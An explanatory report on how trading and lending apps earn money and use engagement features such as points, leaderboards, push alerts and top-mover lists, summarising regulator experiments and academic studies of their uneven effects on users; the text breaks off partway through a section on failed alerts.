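# Engagement optimization in trading and lending apps and its unequal harm to users

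## How trading and lending apps earn money and measure engagement

Trading apps let ordinary people buy and sell shares, options, cryptocurrencies and other investments on their phones. Lending apps offer small loans, such as instalment credit at an online checkout or a cash advance on next week's wages. Both borrow design methods from games and social media to keep people active. Engagement is the measured activity of users, such as sessions, clicks, trades, deposits and loans taken. Engagement optimization means adjusting an app's design to increase that activity. Critics worry that a change with little effect on most users can seriously harm a few. Firms' reasons for making these changes depend largely on how they earn money.

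### How trading apps get paid

Many brokers charge no commission. Robinhood, a US broker founded in 2013, describes itself in its 2025 annual report as the first in the country to offer commission-free stock trading with no account minimum, a model that the rest of the industry then adopted. Commission-free brokers earn part of their money from payment for order flow, which trading firms pay them for sending customers' orders. When a customer taps "buy", the broker passes the order to a wholesale trading firm, which sells the shares itself instead of sending the order to an exchange. The firm earns the spread, the gap between the price at which it buys shares and the slightly higher price at which it sells them, and pays part of it to the broker.

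The broker earns very little on each order. Robinhood Securities, the subsidiary that routes the orders, disclosed that one trading firm paid it 12.35% of the spread during regular market hours in the last quarter of 2025. If buyers are bidding $50.00 for a share and sellers are asking $50.04, that comes to about half a cent a share, or 49 cents on an order for 100 shares. The broker receives this payment whether the customer gains or loses. It receives more when the spread is wider, as it tends to be for thinly traded and volatile shares.

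US rules allow brokers to accept payment for order flow as long as it does not interfere with their duty to seek the best execution for customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021), a set of notices that includes a request for comment on app design, relays the main complaint that these payments, combined with zero commissions, give brokers a reason to encourage frequent trading, and that customers may not be able to see this incentive.

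Most of Robinhood's revenue comes from trading. According to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026), the company took in $1.424 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $867 million, or 61%, came from transactions. Options brought in $399 million and shares only $121 million. Event contracts, which are bets on outcomes such as elections and sports results, brought in $173 million, more than six times as much as a year earlier.

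The rest of the revenue comes from interest and subscriptions. In the third quarter of 2025, Robinhood earned $456 million in net interest and $730 million from transactions. Some of that interest comes from margin loans, which customers use to buy investments, so a trading app can also be a lending app. Subscriptions bring in less but are growing. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's latest earnings call, reports that the paid tier, Robinhood Gold, has 5 million members, up 30% in a year.

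British apps have a somewhat different mix of revenue sources. A 2025 review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that firms earned money from transaction fees, subscriptions and interest on customers' idle cash, and charged a currency fee on most overseas trades. Eight of the 27 firms that answered the FCA's survey also offered contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD is a leveraged bet on an asset's price, made without owning the asset. At leverage of five to one, a $100 deposit controls a $500 position, so a 10% fall in the price wipes out half the deposit. The provider earns the spread and usually a nightly financing charge. Some providers also take the other side of the bet and keep the risk, so they gain when the customer loses.

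*Dopamine trap* (Shah, 2026), a short guide from the investment research firm Edison, concludes that more trading benefits the platform whether or not the investor's trades make money. That holds for order flow, spreads and per-trade fees. It is weaker for subscriptions, since a member pays the same in a quiet month, and for interest on cash, which grows with the customer's balance and shrinks when the customer loses money. A broker also loses a customer's future trades when that customer goes broke. How much this restrains the broker depends on how cheaply it can replace the customer.

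### How lending apps get paid

A lending app may charge interest on the balance and a late fee when a payment fails. Buy now, pay later (BNPL) is short-term instalment credit offered at the checkout. It is often interest-free, and the lender typically charges the merchant instead. The lender pays the merchant the price of the goods minus a percentage, and collects the full price from the shopper in instalments. Merchants accept this because they expect shoppers to buy more.

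A wage advance is a small sum paid before payday and recovered from the user's next wages. The provider may charge an express fee for instant delivery, or ask for a tip. These charges are small relative to the advance but high as an annual rate, because the user has the money for only a short time. A $4 fee on $100 borrowed for ten days is an annual rate of 146%. A flat fee also makes the number of advances matter more to revenue than their size, so four $25 advances bring in four times as much in fees as one $100 advance.

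Unlike a broker, a lender loses its own money when a customer fails to repay. Suppose a BNPL firm keeps $10 on a $200 purchase, and the shopper pays only the first $50 instalment. The firm has sent the merchant $190 and got $50 back. It needs 14 fully repaid purchases to make up the $140, before counting its other costs, so it will turn away anyone whose chance of defaulting in this way is much above one in fifteen. Robinhood has also faced this cost as its lending has grown, and EconoTimes lists provisions for credit losses among the reasons its operating expenses rose by 16% in the third quarter of 2026.

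So lenders have a reason to limit lending, but only to avoid their own losses. Someone who repays on time by skipping a utility bill or taking out another advance looks like a good customer in the lender's accounts.

### What the firms count

Firms can measure customers' activity from their own systems within seconds, while a customer's financial health takes years to show and mostly lies outside the app. Robinhood's annual report defines several measures of activity, none of which depends on whether customers' trades made or lost money. Notional trading volume is the dollar value of all trades executed, and another measure counts options contracts bought or sold. The report also counts "resurrected" customers, who had lapsed and then put money back in or made a transaction.

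Firms also track attention separately from trading. The SEC noted that some features may serve only to get people to open the app more often and stay longer, because that has value to the firm even before anyone trades. Shah cites FCA data in which 21% of users of the most feature-heavy trading apps averaged more than 50 sessions a month, compared with 7% of users of the apps with the fewest features. These figures don't show whether the features caused the extra visits, since people who like to check prices may choose apps with more features.

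### Features, nudges and vulnerability

Digital engagement practices are design features or messages that engage users of a financial platform. The SEC's examples include prizes for completing tasks, leaderboards, confetti after an order, lists of the day's biggest price movers, and notifications that a user has not traded for some days. *Digital engagement practices*, a research note for the FCA by Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), uses the narrower term "gamification" to mean the use of game elements outside games, which covers points and leaderboards but not an ordinary price alert.

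A nudge, in the definition by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein that the SEC cites, changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or much altering the financial incentives. Nudges can help people, and *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022), from the CMA, the UK's competition authority, notes that firms often arrange online choices in ways that help consumers, by showing them relevant products or removing needless steps. A credit nudge is a prompt, default or design choice that makes a person more likely to borrow, borrow more or pay more for a loan. One example is a tip already filled in at $5. Another is the high default leverage that the FCA's *Gaming trading* (2022) describes in some trading apps, because leverage is borrowing and people tend to keep the suggested setting.

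Dark patterns are designs that work against the user. *Dark commercial patterns*, a report for the OECD (McSpedden-Brown, 2022), defines them as practices that "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice". They include nagging, false countdown timers, charges that appear at the last step and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Mild versions, such as a preselected option, may work as well as or better than aggressive ones, partly because people do not notice them. The boundary between dark patterns and ordinary engagement practices is blurred. For example, a leaderboard does not hide or block anything, but it can still lead someone to trade more than they meant to.

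Whether a feature does harm depends partly on who meets it. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The regulator treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk, on which anyone can move, and names four things that raise the risk:

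- poor health, including cognitive impairment
- life events, such as taking on the care of a relative
- low resilience to financial or emotional shocks
- low capability, such as weak numeracy

By this standard, 53% of UK adults showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability in October 2020, during the pandemic, though the FCA notes that not all of them will come to harm. The narrower idea of a fragile user is also useful. A given trade, loan or loss does much more damage to a fragile user than to a typical one. For example, losing $400 on an option might annoy someone with savings but leave someone else unable to pay the rent.

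### How a firm tests a feature

A broker can't tell whether a reminder message makes people trade more by sending it to everyone and watching total trading, because trading also rises and falls for other reasons. For example, *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading*, a Reuters story published by KSL, links some of the activity on brokerage platforms in the third quarter of 2026 to tensions in the Middle East, which led investors to adjust and hedge their portfolios.

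The firm therefore runs an A/B test. It first picks a measure, say trades per user over the next month. Software then assigns each user at random to group A, which keeps the existing app, or group B, which gets the reminder. Since only chance decides who goes where, two large groups will be closely alike in age, wealth, temperament and everything else, and any outside event hits both. At the end of the month an analyst subtracts one average from the other:

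average effect = mean trades per user in B − mean trades per user in A

If group A, which got no reminder, averaged 4.0 trades per user and group B, which got one, averaged 4.4, the reminder added 0.4 trades per user, or 10%. The analyst checks that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size, and the firm then sends the reminder to everybody.

The firm can only compare the two groups' averages, because no one can observe what a particular user in group B would have done without the reminder. An effect of 0.4 could mean that every user traded slightly more, or that 95 users in 100 ignored the reminder and the other five made eight extra trades each. The second case is a heterogeneous effect, one that differs in size or sign from one user to another.

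Analysts can recover some of this by comparing groups of users within the test. In an experiment by Gathergood and colleagues, about 10,000 people traded on a mock app that had either no added features or one of several. In one version, prices flickered red and green as they moved. On average, the flicker produced no statistically significant rise in trading, but people with low financial literacy increased their trading by more than people with high financial literacy did. The researchers found this difference because they had measured literacy. A firm with data only on clicks and trades would have missed it and judged the feature harmless.

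Firms can also repeat such tests cheaply and on a huge scale, which McSpedden-Brown gives as one reason manipulative design is a bigger concern online than similar tricks in a shop.

With enough past data, a firm can tailor its messages to each user. A model uses data such as the user's past trades, the hour at which they open the app and the alerts they have tapped to estimate how likely they are to respond to each available message. The app sends the message with the highest estimate, records what happens, and feeds the result back into the model. More refined models predict uplift, the extra activity a message causes compared with sending nothing.

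How far trading apps do this is harder to establish. In 2021 the SEC described what the tools allow, writing that firms "may" use machine learning to tailor features to groups of investors. It also asked firms what their models were built to maximise, suggesting revenue as a possible answer. The FCA looked closely at 12 firms for its 2025 review and found that they did not use many digital engagement practices, although some had notifications switched on by default.

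### How many people use these apps, and why

In the FCA's Financial Lives survey for 2024, 3% of UK adults, or 1.6 million people, were using a trading app. Men were more likely than women to use one (5% against 1%), and 47% of users were aged 18 to 34. The number of accounts is higher. Four firms opened 1.15 million accounts in the first four months of 2021, and Gathergood and colleagues report that the same four opened another 2.47 million over the following three years. The survey is a better measure of how many people use trading apps, because one person can hold several accounts or stop using one.

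Robinhood had 26.8 million funded customers in the third quarter of 2025, up 10% from a year earlier, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood posts record Revenues of $1.27 billion in Q3 2025*. This is the company's own count and includes some customers outside the United States, so it can't be converted into a share of US adults.

Many of these people had not invested before, and one argument for the apps is that they make it easier to start. A customer with $20 could do little with a traditional broker that charged a commission on each trade and sold only whole shares. Robinhood now sells fractions of a share from $1, lets people invest small amounts automatically on a schedule, and adds a percentage to eligible retirement contributions. Competitors also dropped their commissions, so investors who have never used Robinhood pay less too. The FCA accepts that easier access can improve people's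 financial lives. Shah, who is critical of the apps' game-like features overall, grants that they can draw in people who find ordinary brokerage sites intimidating, and that an app can just as well reward finishing a course or holding a diversified portfolio.

The argument for lending apps is similar. Someone without a credit card who has to pay for a $150 car repair before payday may otherwise have to choose between an overdraft, a payday loan and missing work. An interest-free instalment plan costs that person nothing if repaid on time, and even an advance with a $4 fee can be cheaper than a missed shift. The benefit is largest for people with little money and few other lenders, who are also the people a badly timed loan can hurt most.

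## Points, prizes and leaderboards in trading apps

Much of the public evidence on game-like features comes from mock trading apps that regulators and academics build for experiments. As in a firm's A/B tests, one group gets a plain version of the app, and each of the other groups gets a version with an added feature. Participants trade with play money, but a small real payment usually depends on their results, which gives them some reason to trade carefully.

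*Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), a report by Canada's Ontario Securities Commission, covers 12 trading platforms that researchers examined in September 2021. Four offered prizes of unpredictable value, three gave points or similar rewards, and two had leaderboards. Eight showed users what other people were trading, for example in lists of popular stocks, and five let users post to or follow one another.

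*Gamification & Influencers in Finance* (Marie-Hélène Broihanne, 2023), a set of slides for the French markets regulator, sums up the main concerns. Game-like features may shift people's attention from reasoned decisions to emotion and social responses, and may lead them to misunderstand chance.

### Points, badges and prize draws

People tend to overvalue points, and they like to see a total go up even when it is arbitrary. Prizes of uncertain value are also attractive, because people pay more attention to the size of a prize than to the chance of winning it. One platform in the survey by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) offered new users a free share worth up to $4,500, though the average value was $15. Someone who wins may also feel they are on a streak, or treat the winnings as money they can afford to lose.

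The OSC tested points on 2,430 Canadians aged 18 to 65, just over half of whom held investments. Each participant got $10,000 of play money to spread across six invented stocks, whose prices followed those of real small technology companies. They could trade without fees for seven simulated weeks. They earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more, depending on their portfolio's final value.

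One group also earned 100 points for every purchase or sale, with 1,200 points worth one cent. People who earned points made 25.5 trades on average, compared with 18.4 for people with the plain app. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the points led to 7.2 extra trades per person, an increase of 39% (confidence interval 5.4 to 9.0 trades), for which each person earned points worth about 0.6 cents.

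The points group's portfolios finished at $12,421 on average, slightly above the plain app's $12,395. But trading was free and lasted only seven rounds, so frequent trading could do little damage, and the OSC had not expected a difference.

Broihanne (2023), in *Gamification and Copy Trading in Finance*, gives preliminary results from an experiment on badges and confetti, which have no cash value. The French regulator, the AMF, commissioned the work. Its press release, *Gamification tends to increase investment risk-taking*, gives the sample as 366 students in a Strasbourg laboratory in May and June 2023. The students divided money between a risky and a safe asset 16 times. As Gathergood and colleagues summarise the results, badges for risky portfolios led students to put more into the risky asset, and badges for safe portfolios led them to put more into the safe one. Confetti and messages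 of encouragement did not change how much risk they took. The press release's title is too broad, because only the badges for risky portfolios increased risk-taking.

Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican combined confetti, badges and encouraging messages in one mock app. According to the OSC, people who used it waited 14% longer to sell an asset that could crash to zero at any moment. The researchers tested the three features together, so the badges alone may account for the effect.

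### Leaderboards, social feeds and copy trading

A leaderboard ranks users, usually by recent returns. This encourages them to compare themselves with others and chase short-term gains, and a high rank may make them overconfident. On a social feed, users post about their trades and collect likes. People may keep quiet about their losses to save face, so readers can think winning is more common than it is. Copy trading lets users easily reproduce the trades of someone who appears to be doing well.

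The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited* describes a second trial, from 2024, which kept the format of the first and had 3,509 people in five groups of about 700. One group saw a feed with four invented posts each week, another saw the exact trades of a supposedly successful trader, and a third saw a table of how many users had bought and sold each stock. These three displays promoted the same stocks in any given week. The fourth group saw a leaderboard of weekly returns, and the fifth had the plain app.

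The feed raised the share of trading in the promoted stocks by 12%, and copy trading raised it by 18%. The table of purchases and sales had no effect. The OSC suggests that people follow a prompt more readily when it is easier to interpret, and the trader's exact orders were the easiest. It also thinks the trial understates the effect of copy trading, since participants had to type in each copied trade and real apps can copy trades automatically. But participants had little other information about the stocks, which probably gave the posts and the trader more influence than they would have in a real app.

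None of the four displays made people trade more often. Copy trading did not change the number of trades, even though the featured trader made 22 trades and people with the plain app averaged 18. People with the feed made about two fewer trades, but the difference was not significant by the OSC's test. The leaderboard cut trading by 2.5 trades, or 14%, which was significant and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In a follow-up analysis, they found that people near the top and bottom of the board traded less, while people in the middle traded more.

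The top-traded list in the 2022 trial had a similar effect to the feed. Each week it showed three stocks as the most actively traded. People who saw it made about as many trades as people who did not, but the listed stocks made up 50% of the value they traded, compared with 44% in the plain app.

Social features seem to change what people buy more than how often they buy. That hurts users if the promoted investments are worse or riskier than the ones users would have chosen themselves. In Broihanne's experiment, students who could copy the best performer of the previous four rounds put more money into the risky asset. This makes sense, because the leader over a short period has often taken a large risk and got lucky.

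Data from a real platform are more mixed. Liu and colleagues (2014) analysed more than 28 million trades and found that copied trades made money 84% of the time and independent trades 59% of the time, according to the OSC's summary. Losing copied trades, however, lost 0.9% on average, against 0.38% for losing independent trades. Frequent small wins can make copying look safer than it is. Even so, these averages imply that copied trades roughly broke even and independent trades lost slightly, so copying was not clearly the worse choice.

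### The FCA's test of four features

The FCA's experiment was larger, and it charged participants for trading. Gathergood and colleagues recruited UK adults from an online panel, about half of them users of trading apps, and 9,140 completed the task. Each received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p, to spread across six shares and three funds. For the next five minutes, prices moved unpredictably around the same average growth rate, and participants paid a 2% fee on any further trades. They could also switch to a typing task that paid 1p for each short code they copied correctly. The most profitable plan was to invest everything at the start, make no further trades and spend the time typing.

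One group had the plain app. The other four each had one added feature:

- **Flashing prices:** prices flickered red and green, with arrows to match.
- **Push notifications:** every 15 seconds a message reported a price move and asked whether it was time to buy or sell. Messages also appeared during the typing task.
- **Leaderboard:** participants saw the best returns from an earlier pilot and their own live position.
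- **Points and prize draw:** after a first award of 1,000 points, each purchase had a 70% chance of earning 1,000 more. Points improved the odds of winning £10, but with so many entrants the draw was worth about 0.1p a person.

People with the plain app made 13.6 trades on average. Notifications added 1.5 trades and the prize draw 1.6. The other two features had no statistically significant effect on the number of trades. The table gives the changes as percentages, with intervals and literacy figures calculated from the researchers' regression results.

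| Feature | Change in trades, everyone (95% interval) | Low financial literacy | Medium or high financial literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing prices | 0% (−5% to +5%) | +16% | −2% |
| Push notifications | +11% (+5% to +16%) | +23% | +9% |
| Leaderboard | +4% (−1% to +10%) | +28% | +1% |
| Points and prize draw | +12% (+6% to +18%) | +28% | +10% |

The null result is stronger for the flashing prices than for the leaderboard. The flashing prices had an average effect close to zero, but the leaderboard could have raised trading by as much as 10%. People with the leaderboard also bought 6% more shares, although the researchers had not planned to test that outcome.

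No feature made people's final portfolios significantly riskier. In the plain app, the riskiest investments made up 30% of the shares people held. There was some sign of riskier trading along the way. Those investments accounted for 36% of trades in the plain app, and notifications raised that share by 3.5 percentage points and the prize draw by 2. The notifications mentioned only medium- and high-risk shares, so they may have steered people towards them. The prize draw did not single out riskier shares, so its effect is harder to explain.

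Trading returns did not differ significantly between the groups either. They averaged 22% in the plain app but varied so much between people that the study could not have detected a small drop. Each extra trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, so one or two more would make little difference.

Every feature reduced what participants earned from the typing task. People with the plain app copied an average of 15.1 codes, and the reductions ranged from 1.1 codes with flashing prices to 3.8 with notifications. Notifications therefore cost the average person nearly 4p, a noticeable sum next to a 50p stake, though some of this may be because the messages interrupted the typing. Despite spending more time in the app, people didn't open the pages about their investments more often with any feature, and they opened them slightly less often with flashing prices.

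### Which participants responded most

Gathergood and colleagues also checked whether people's responses varied with six traits: financial literacy, financial resilience, gambling-like investing, sex, age and income. With four features and two outcomes (the number of trades and the riskiness of the final portfolio), that makes 48 comparisons. Nine were significant at the usual 5% level. If no trait made any difference, chance would still produce two or three.

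Two of the nine concern financial literacy. The researchers counted people as having low literacy if they correctly answered at most one of three basic questions about interest, inflation and diversification. These people made up 13% of the sample. The leaderboard and the flashing prices each raised their trading significantly more than other people's. The difference was in the same direction for the other two features but was not significant. These estimates are rough, and the interval for the 28% rise from the leaderboard is about 10% to 49%.

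Notifications increased the number of trades by 17% among women and about 4% among men, and the prize draw increased it by 18% among women and 6% among men. Both differences between women and men were only just statistically significant.

The other five results concern age. Flashing prices affected the number of trades more among people under 35 than among older people, and all four features increased the riskiness of final portfolios more among the young. The four results on risk are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all use the same young people in the plain app as their baseline. That group held safer portfolios than the older people did. If that difference was due to chance, it would make every feature seem to lead young people to hold riskier portfolios.

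The researchers adjusted their main results for the number of comparisons, but not these nine. A strict adjustment for 48 comparisons would require a p-value of about 0.001. The smallest of the nine, for literacy and the leaderboard, is about 0.003, so none would pass. The literacy result has the best support, since it held up after the researchers allowed for age and sex. According to the OSC, an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican also found that game-like features had less effect on risk-taking among people with higher literacy scores.

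People with low incomes or little financial resilience did not respond significantly more than others. The same was true of people whose investing resembled problem gambling, but fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about this, so a difference of 20% either way is still possible. Even an equal response can do more harm to vulnerable users.

### Play money and real trading

The main objection to all of these experiments is that participants traded for very small sums in a single sitting. Many may have traded mainly for something to do. In the FCA's experiment, people with the plain app made nearly 14 trades in five minutes, although the best plan was to make none after the start. The OSC found that its participants also differed from real investors in not showing the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell winning investments and hold on to losing ones. It suspects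 that they cared less about risk because the money was not theirs. If people with little at stake are easier to influence with points, the experiments overstate the effect.

The experiments may also understate the features' effects, because they tested features mostly one at a time and for a few minutes, while a real app can combine several and its customers may use it for years. A single session also can't show whether using a feature becomes a habit or its effect wears off. Gathergood and colleagues note that celebratory messages can lose their force as the novelty fades.

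Random assignment means that the features themselves caused the differences within each experiment. About 15% of the people who began the FCA's experiment dropped out, but at similar rates in every group. Points increased trading in two experiments with different designs in different countries, by 39% where trading was free and by 12% where it carried a fee. Field studies of real brokers' customers have also found that notifications increase trading. No such check exists for flashing prices, trader leaderboards or prize draws, which Gathergood and colleagues believed they were the first to test on trading.

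Points and notifications therefore probably make real customers trade more, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiments did not show that the extra trading lowers investment returns. That concern comes from studies of real accounts, in which frequent traders earned less. Gathergood and colleagues say it is unclear how far this still holds now that many apps charge little or no commission.

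### Practice accounts

Many real apps also offer practice accounts, where beginners can trade with play money before making a deposit. These accounts can teach people how the app works without risking their savings, but they can also give people a false sense that they are good at trading. There is a precedent in gambling, where free versions of slot machines used to pay out more generously than the real ones, so the average player came out ahead, until Britain's Gambling Commission banned the practice.

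Andrade, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Trading is a losing game*, opened practice accounts in the 14 most popular CFD apps in the UK. According to the apps' own risk warnings, between 65% and 89% of customers' accounts lose money. The FCA requires firms to disclose this figure, but 18 of the 57 warnings the researchers found left it out. Only five of the apps had a warning in their main tabs.

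In the week after sign-up, the apps sent 77 emails and 60 push notifications to the practice accounts. Nearly all the emails contained marketing, such as product reminders, and three offered a financial incentive to open a real account. Most of the emails included a risk warning, but usually in smaller type than the rest of the text and rarely at the top.

The researchers also analysed 31 lessons from 12 of the apps. The lessons presented success as a matter of practice, strategy and self-control. One suggested that a learner might win 10 of their first 50 trades and 25 of the next 50. Andrade and colleagues argue that people improve this way when learning to ride a bicycle, but that luck largely decides who makes money on CFDs. Someone who believes the lesson may take a loss as a reason to keep practising.

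The audit covers what beginners see but does not measure what they do next or whether practice trades paid off better than real ones. Practice can improve trading in some circumstances. In a study by Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2015), which the OSC cites, investors played trading games that gave feedback on their emotions and biases. When they later traded with real money, they were less prone to the disposition effect.

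## Push notifications and lists of popular stocks

A push notification is a message that an app sends to a phone's screen, even when the app is closed. Trading apps send them to confirm orders and deposits and to report changes in share prices. Lists inside the app, such as the day's biggest movers, also point users to particular stocks.

A stock alert can cost a user money even when it is accurate. Suppose a share rises 6% in a morning and an app sends an alert about it. A user who had not been thinking about the company opens the app and buys within the hour. The user pays the spread and may borrow more than usual to make the trade. If thousands of others saw the same alert or list of popular stocks, their buying may already have pushed the price too high, and the user loses money when it falls back.

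Attention affects buying more than selling. According to the website The Evidence-Based Investor, the finance professors Brad Barber and Terrance Odean argued in 2008 that small investors cannot study every stock, so they buy from the few that catch their eye. They have far fewer stocks to consider when they sell, because most own only a few.

A price alert can give a user new information without helping them decide whether to buy. By the time an app reports that a stock has risen 5%, a buyer has to pay the higher price, so the alert helps only if it can be used to predict what the price will do next. Alerts about a user's own account, such as confirmation that an order has gone through, are useful regardless of what the market does.

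### Alerts and leverage at a CFD broker

*Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2020) uses records from a UK-licensed broker that offered contracts for difference (CFDs). Customers could choose leverage of up to ten on each share trade. The data cover 243,617 customers and 3.5 million transactions between January 2016 and March 2018. The broker began sending alerts in February 2017 and sent more than 20 million over the next 13 months. In a typical alert, it told customers only that a certain share was up over 5%, which anyone could already look up.

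Customers traded the named stock within 24 hours of 1.39% of the alerts, and half of those trades came within 81 minutes. The researchers' estimates imply about 14 extra trades per 1,000 alerts. Trading in other stocks did not change, so the alerts seem to have added trades instead of shifting them from other stocks. On average, more than 2,000 customers received an alert about each price change, enough to produce nearly 30 extra trades.

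To measure the effect of alerts on risk, Arnold and colleagues took the first alert that each customer received about a stock. They compared the leverage of the customer's last trade in the week before the alert with that of their first trade in the named stock in the 24 hours after it. They made the same comparison for customers who traded that stock at the same time without an alert, and subtracted one change from the other. Both groups could see the same news, so the remaining difference should be the effect of the alert.

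The alert raised leverage by 0.19, for example from 5.00 to 5.19. On a $100 deposit, that makes the position $19 larger, so a 10% fall in the share price costs the customer another $1.90. The amount per trade is small, but the increase in leverage equals 12.5% of the usual variation in a customer's own leverage, and the researchers consider it remarkable for such a simple message. They found an effect of similar relative size in currency trading, where customers could use leverage of up to 400.

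The main weakness is that the broker chose who got each alert. It was more likely to alert people who had recently looked up the stock, who might have taken more risk anyway. The researchers repeated the analysis using only customers who had never opened the broker's information page on any stock, and got a similar result. The result also held when they left out alerts sent on the day of news about the company or the day after. When they pretended that the alerts had gone out one, two or three days earlier, they found no effect. They also compared recipients' behaviour after an alert with their behaviour after similar price moves in the period before the broker sent alerts, and leverage was again higher after an alert. These checks make it unlikely that targeting or news explains the whole effect, although random assignment would have been more convincing.

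The effect varied between customers:

| Customers | Increase in leverage after an alert |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 |
| Women | 0.07 (not statistically significant) |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 0.21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 0.14 |
| Had sold the same stock at a loss | 0.14 |
| Had sold the same stock at a gain | 0.08 |

Less experienced customers also responded more, but only by about 0.03. Losses made a larger difference, especially on positions that customers still held. Customers whose open position in the stock was losing money raised their leverage by 0.15 after an alert, while those with a gain hardly changed theirs. Alerts may therefore have the most influence on people who are already losing money.

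In the FCA's experiment, notifications increased the number of trades more among women than among men. The two results can both be right, because one is about how often people traded and the other is about how much they borrowed.

Arnold and colleagues found that the alerts had no significant effect on the return from each trade. The stocks named in alerts did no better or worse than other stocks over the next 100 days, which suggests the alerts held no useful information about future prices. Higher leverage made customers' gains and losses larger without making the average trade worse. A fragile user can still be worse off, because a larger loss may do damage that an equally large gain does not undo.

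### Robinhood's 5% alerts

Robinhood automatically alerted customers when a stock they owned or were watching had risen or fallen 5% in a day. Because the rule was fixed, Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages’ Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, could work out when the alerts went out without seeing anyone's account. In US trading records for 2017 to 2020, he found about 137,000 cases in which a stock rose 5% and 142,000 in which one fell 5%.

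These records do not identify the traders, so Moss picked out individual investors' trades by their prices. Wholesale trading firms often fill small investors' orders at a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote. In the 15 minutes before a 5% rise triggered an alert, these investors made an average of 29 trades in the stock. In the next 15 minutes they made about eight more than that, an increase of 27%. After a 5% fall, the increase was six trades. Trading returned to its earlier level within about an hour. Moss estimates that 1% of the Robinhood customers who owned the stock traded it in that hour.

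News often causes a 5% price move, and trading by small investors was already rising before the alerts. Moss estimated how much of the increase would have happened anyway from the trades of all other investors, who respond to the same news but are unlikely to respond to Robinhood's messages. He also tested whether people react to 5% because it is a round number. At 4%, which did not trigger an alert, the jump was about 85% smaller. Finally, he tested whether other brokers' customers were also reacting at 5% by looking at stocks that moved 5% while Robinhood was down. Those customers could still trade, but there was no significant jump.

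This is strong evidence that the alerts caused the burst of trading. Moss's main estimate of about 25% probably understates how much Robinhood's own customers responded, because the 29 trades include those of other brokers' customers. But without account data, he could not tell which people responded or whether the same people responded each time.

The alerts mostly led people to trade against price moves rather than chase rising prices. Sales made up 75% of the extra trades after a rise, and purchases made up 83% after a fall. Most people who got the alerts already owned the stock, so they could sell as easily as buy. The AMF cites a 2022 study by Glaze that also found heavy selling by Robinhood users after rises of 5% or more, but no such effect after falls. The AMF takes this as a sign that the alerts strengthen the disposition effect.

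Moss did not find that trades made after alerts were worse than usual. He tested how well small investors' buying and selling predicted a stock's return over the following week. Their trading became slightly more predictive after alerts about price rises and stayed about as predictive after alerts about falls. He concludes that the alerts made no meaningful difference to how well informed these investors were as a group. This is weak evidence about individuals, and the test does not count the costs of the extra trades.

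### Lists and herding

A list of top movers also reaches people who do not own the stocks on it, and most of them can respond only by buying. If many buy at once, they push up the price that they and later buyers pay, and the price can fall back once the rush ends. According to UC Davis' *What Effect is Brokerage Robinhood Having on Stock Market?*, short-sellers, who profit when a price falls, noticed this pattern and bet against the stocks that Robinhood users were buying.

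Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns*, found that Robinhood users favored attention-grabbing stocks more than other small investors did. The stocks they bought most heavily each day had an average abnormal return of −4.7% over the next 20 days, according to an abstract of the paper on The Evidence-Based Investor. An abnormal return is the difference between a stock's actual return and the return expected from general market movements, so someone who put $1,000 into one of these stocks would, on average, end up with about $47 less than expected. UC Davis puts the fall at 9% in the most extreme cases of herding.

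It is harder to show that the app's design caused the herding. When Robinhood had an outage, trading fell most in the stocks getting the most attention. This shows that its users did much of the trading in those stocks, but they may have been drawn to such stocks before they ever opened the app. Barber and colleagues think the herding happened partly because Robinhood attracts inexperienced investors and partly because its features affect what they buy. Moss, summarising an earlier version of the paper, says the app's "Top Mover" list played a key role in coordinating the herding.

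*Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, reports an experiment in which people traded more on platforms with confetti and badges than on plain ones. Self-selection, meaning who chose each platform, accounted for 70% of the difference, and the features accounted for only 30%. The experiment did not test lists of stocks, so the split could be different for them. In the OSC's mock app, which randomly assigned who saw a top-traded list, the list raised the listed stocks' share of trading, so a list can steer people even without self-selection.

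Ardia and Cenesizoglu (2025), in *Examining High-Frequency Patterns in Robinhood Users’ Trading Behavior*, tracked the number of Robinhood users holding each stock from hour to hour. The number grew more after extreme price moves than after moderate ones. Users responded to price moves from earlier hours but not to those within the same hour. This delay is consistent with people learning about price moves from lists and alerts, but they could also be reading the news.

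The −4.7% is the return on only the stocks that users bought most heavily, not on users' accounts. Some users will have bought before the rush and sold at a profit. Robinhood users' ordinary choices may also be better than these episodes suggest. According to Washington State University's *Robinhood users target simplicity in choosing stocks* (2026), users tended to favour companies that are easy to understand, whose shares outperformed those of more complex companies during the study period.

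### Random and failed alerts

Randomly choosing which news people see helps separate the effect of an alert from the effect of the news itself. Laptev, Lawrence and colleagues (2017) analysed an experiment in which Yahoo Finance promoted a random selection of companies' earnings announcements to its users. Because the selection was random, any difference in how the market responded between promoted and other announcements should come from the extra attention. The researchers say their results support earlier findings that media attention affects investors.

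In *Push to Read and Trade*, Chen studied a financial app that uses a recommender system to match news to each user, so people mostly get alerts about stocks they already follow. Simply comparing people who did and did not get an alert would therefore be misleading. But about 7% of the alerts never arrive, because of problems such as network congestion on the platform's side, so Chen compared users whose alerts arrived with users whose alerts failed.

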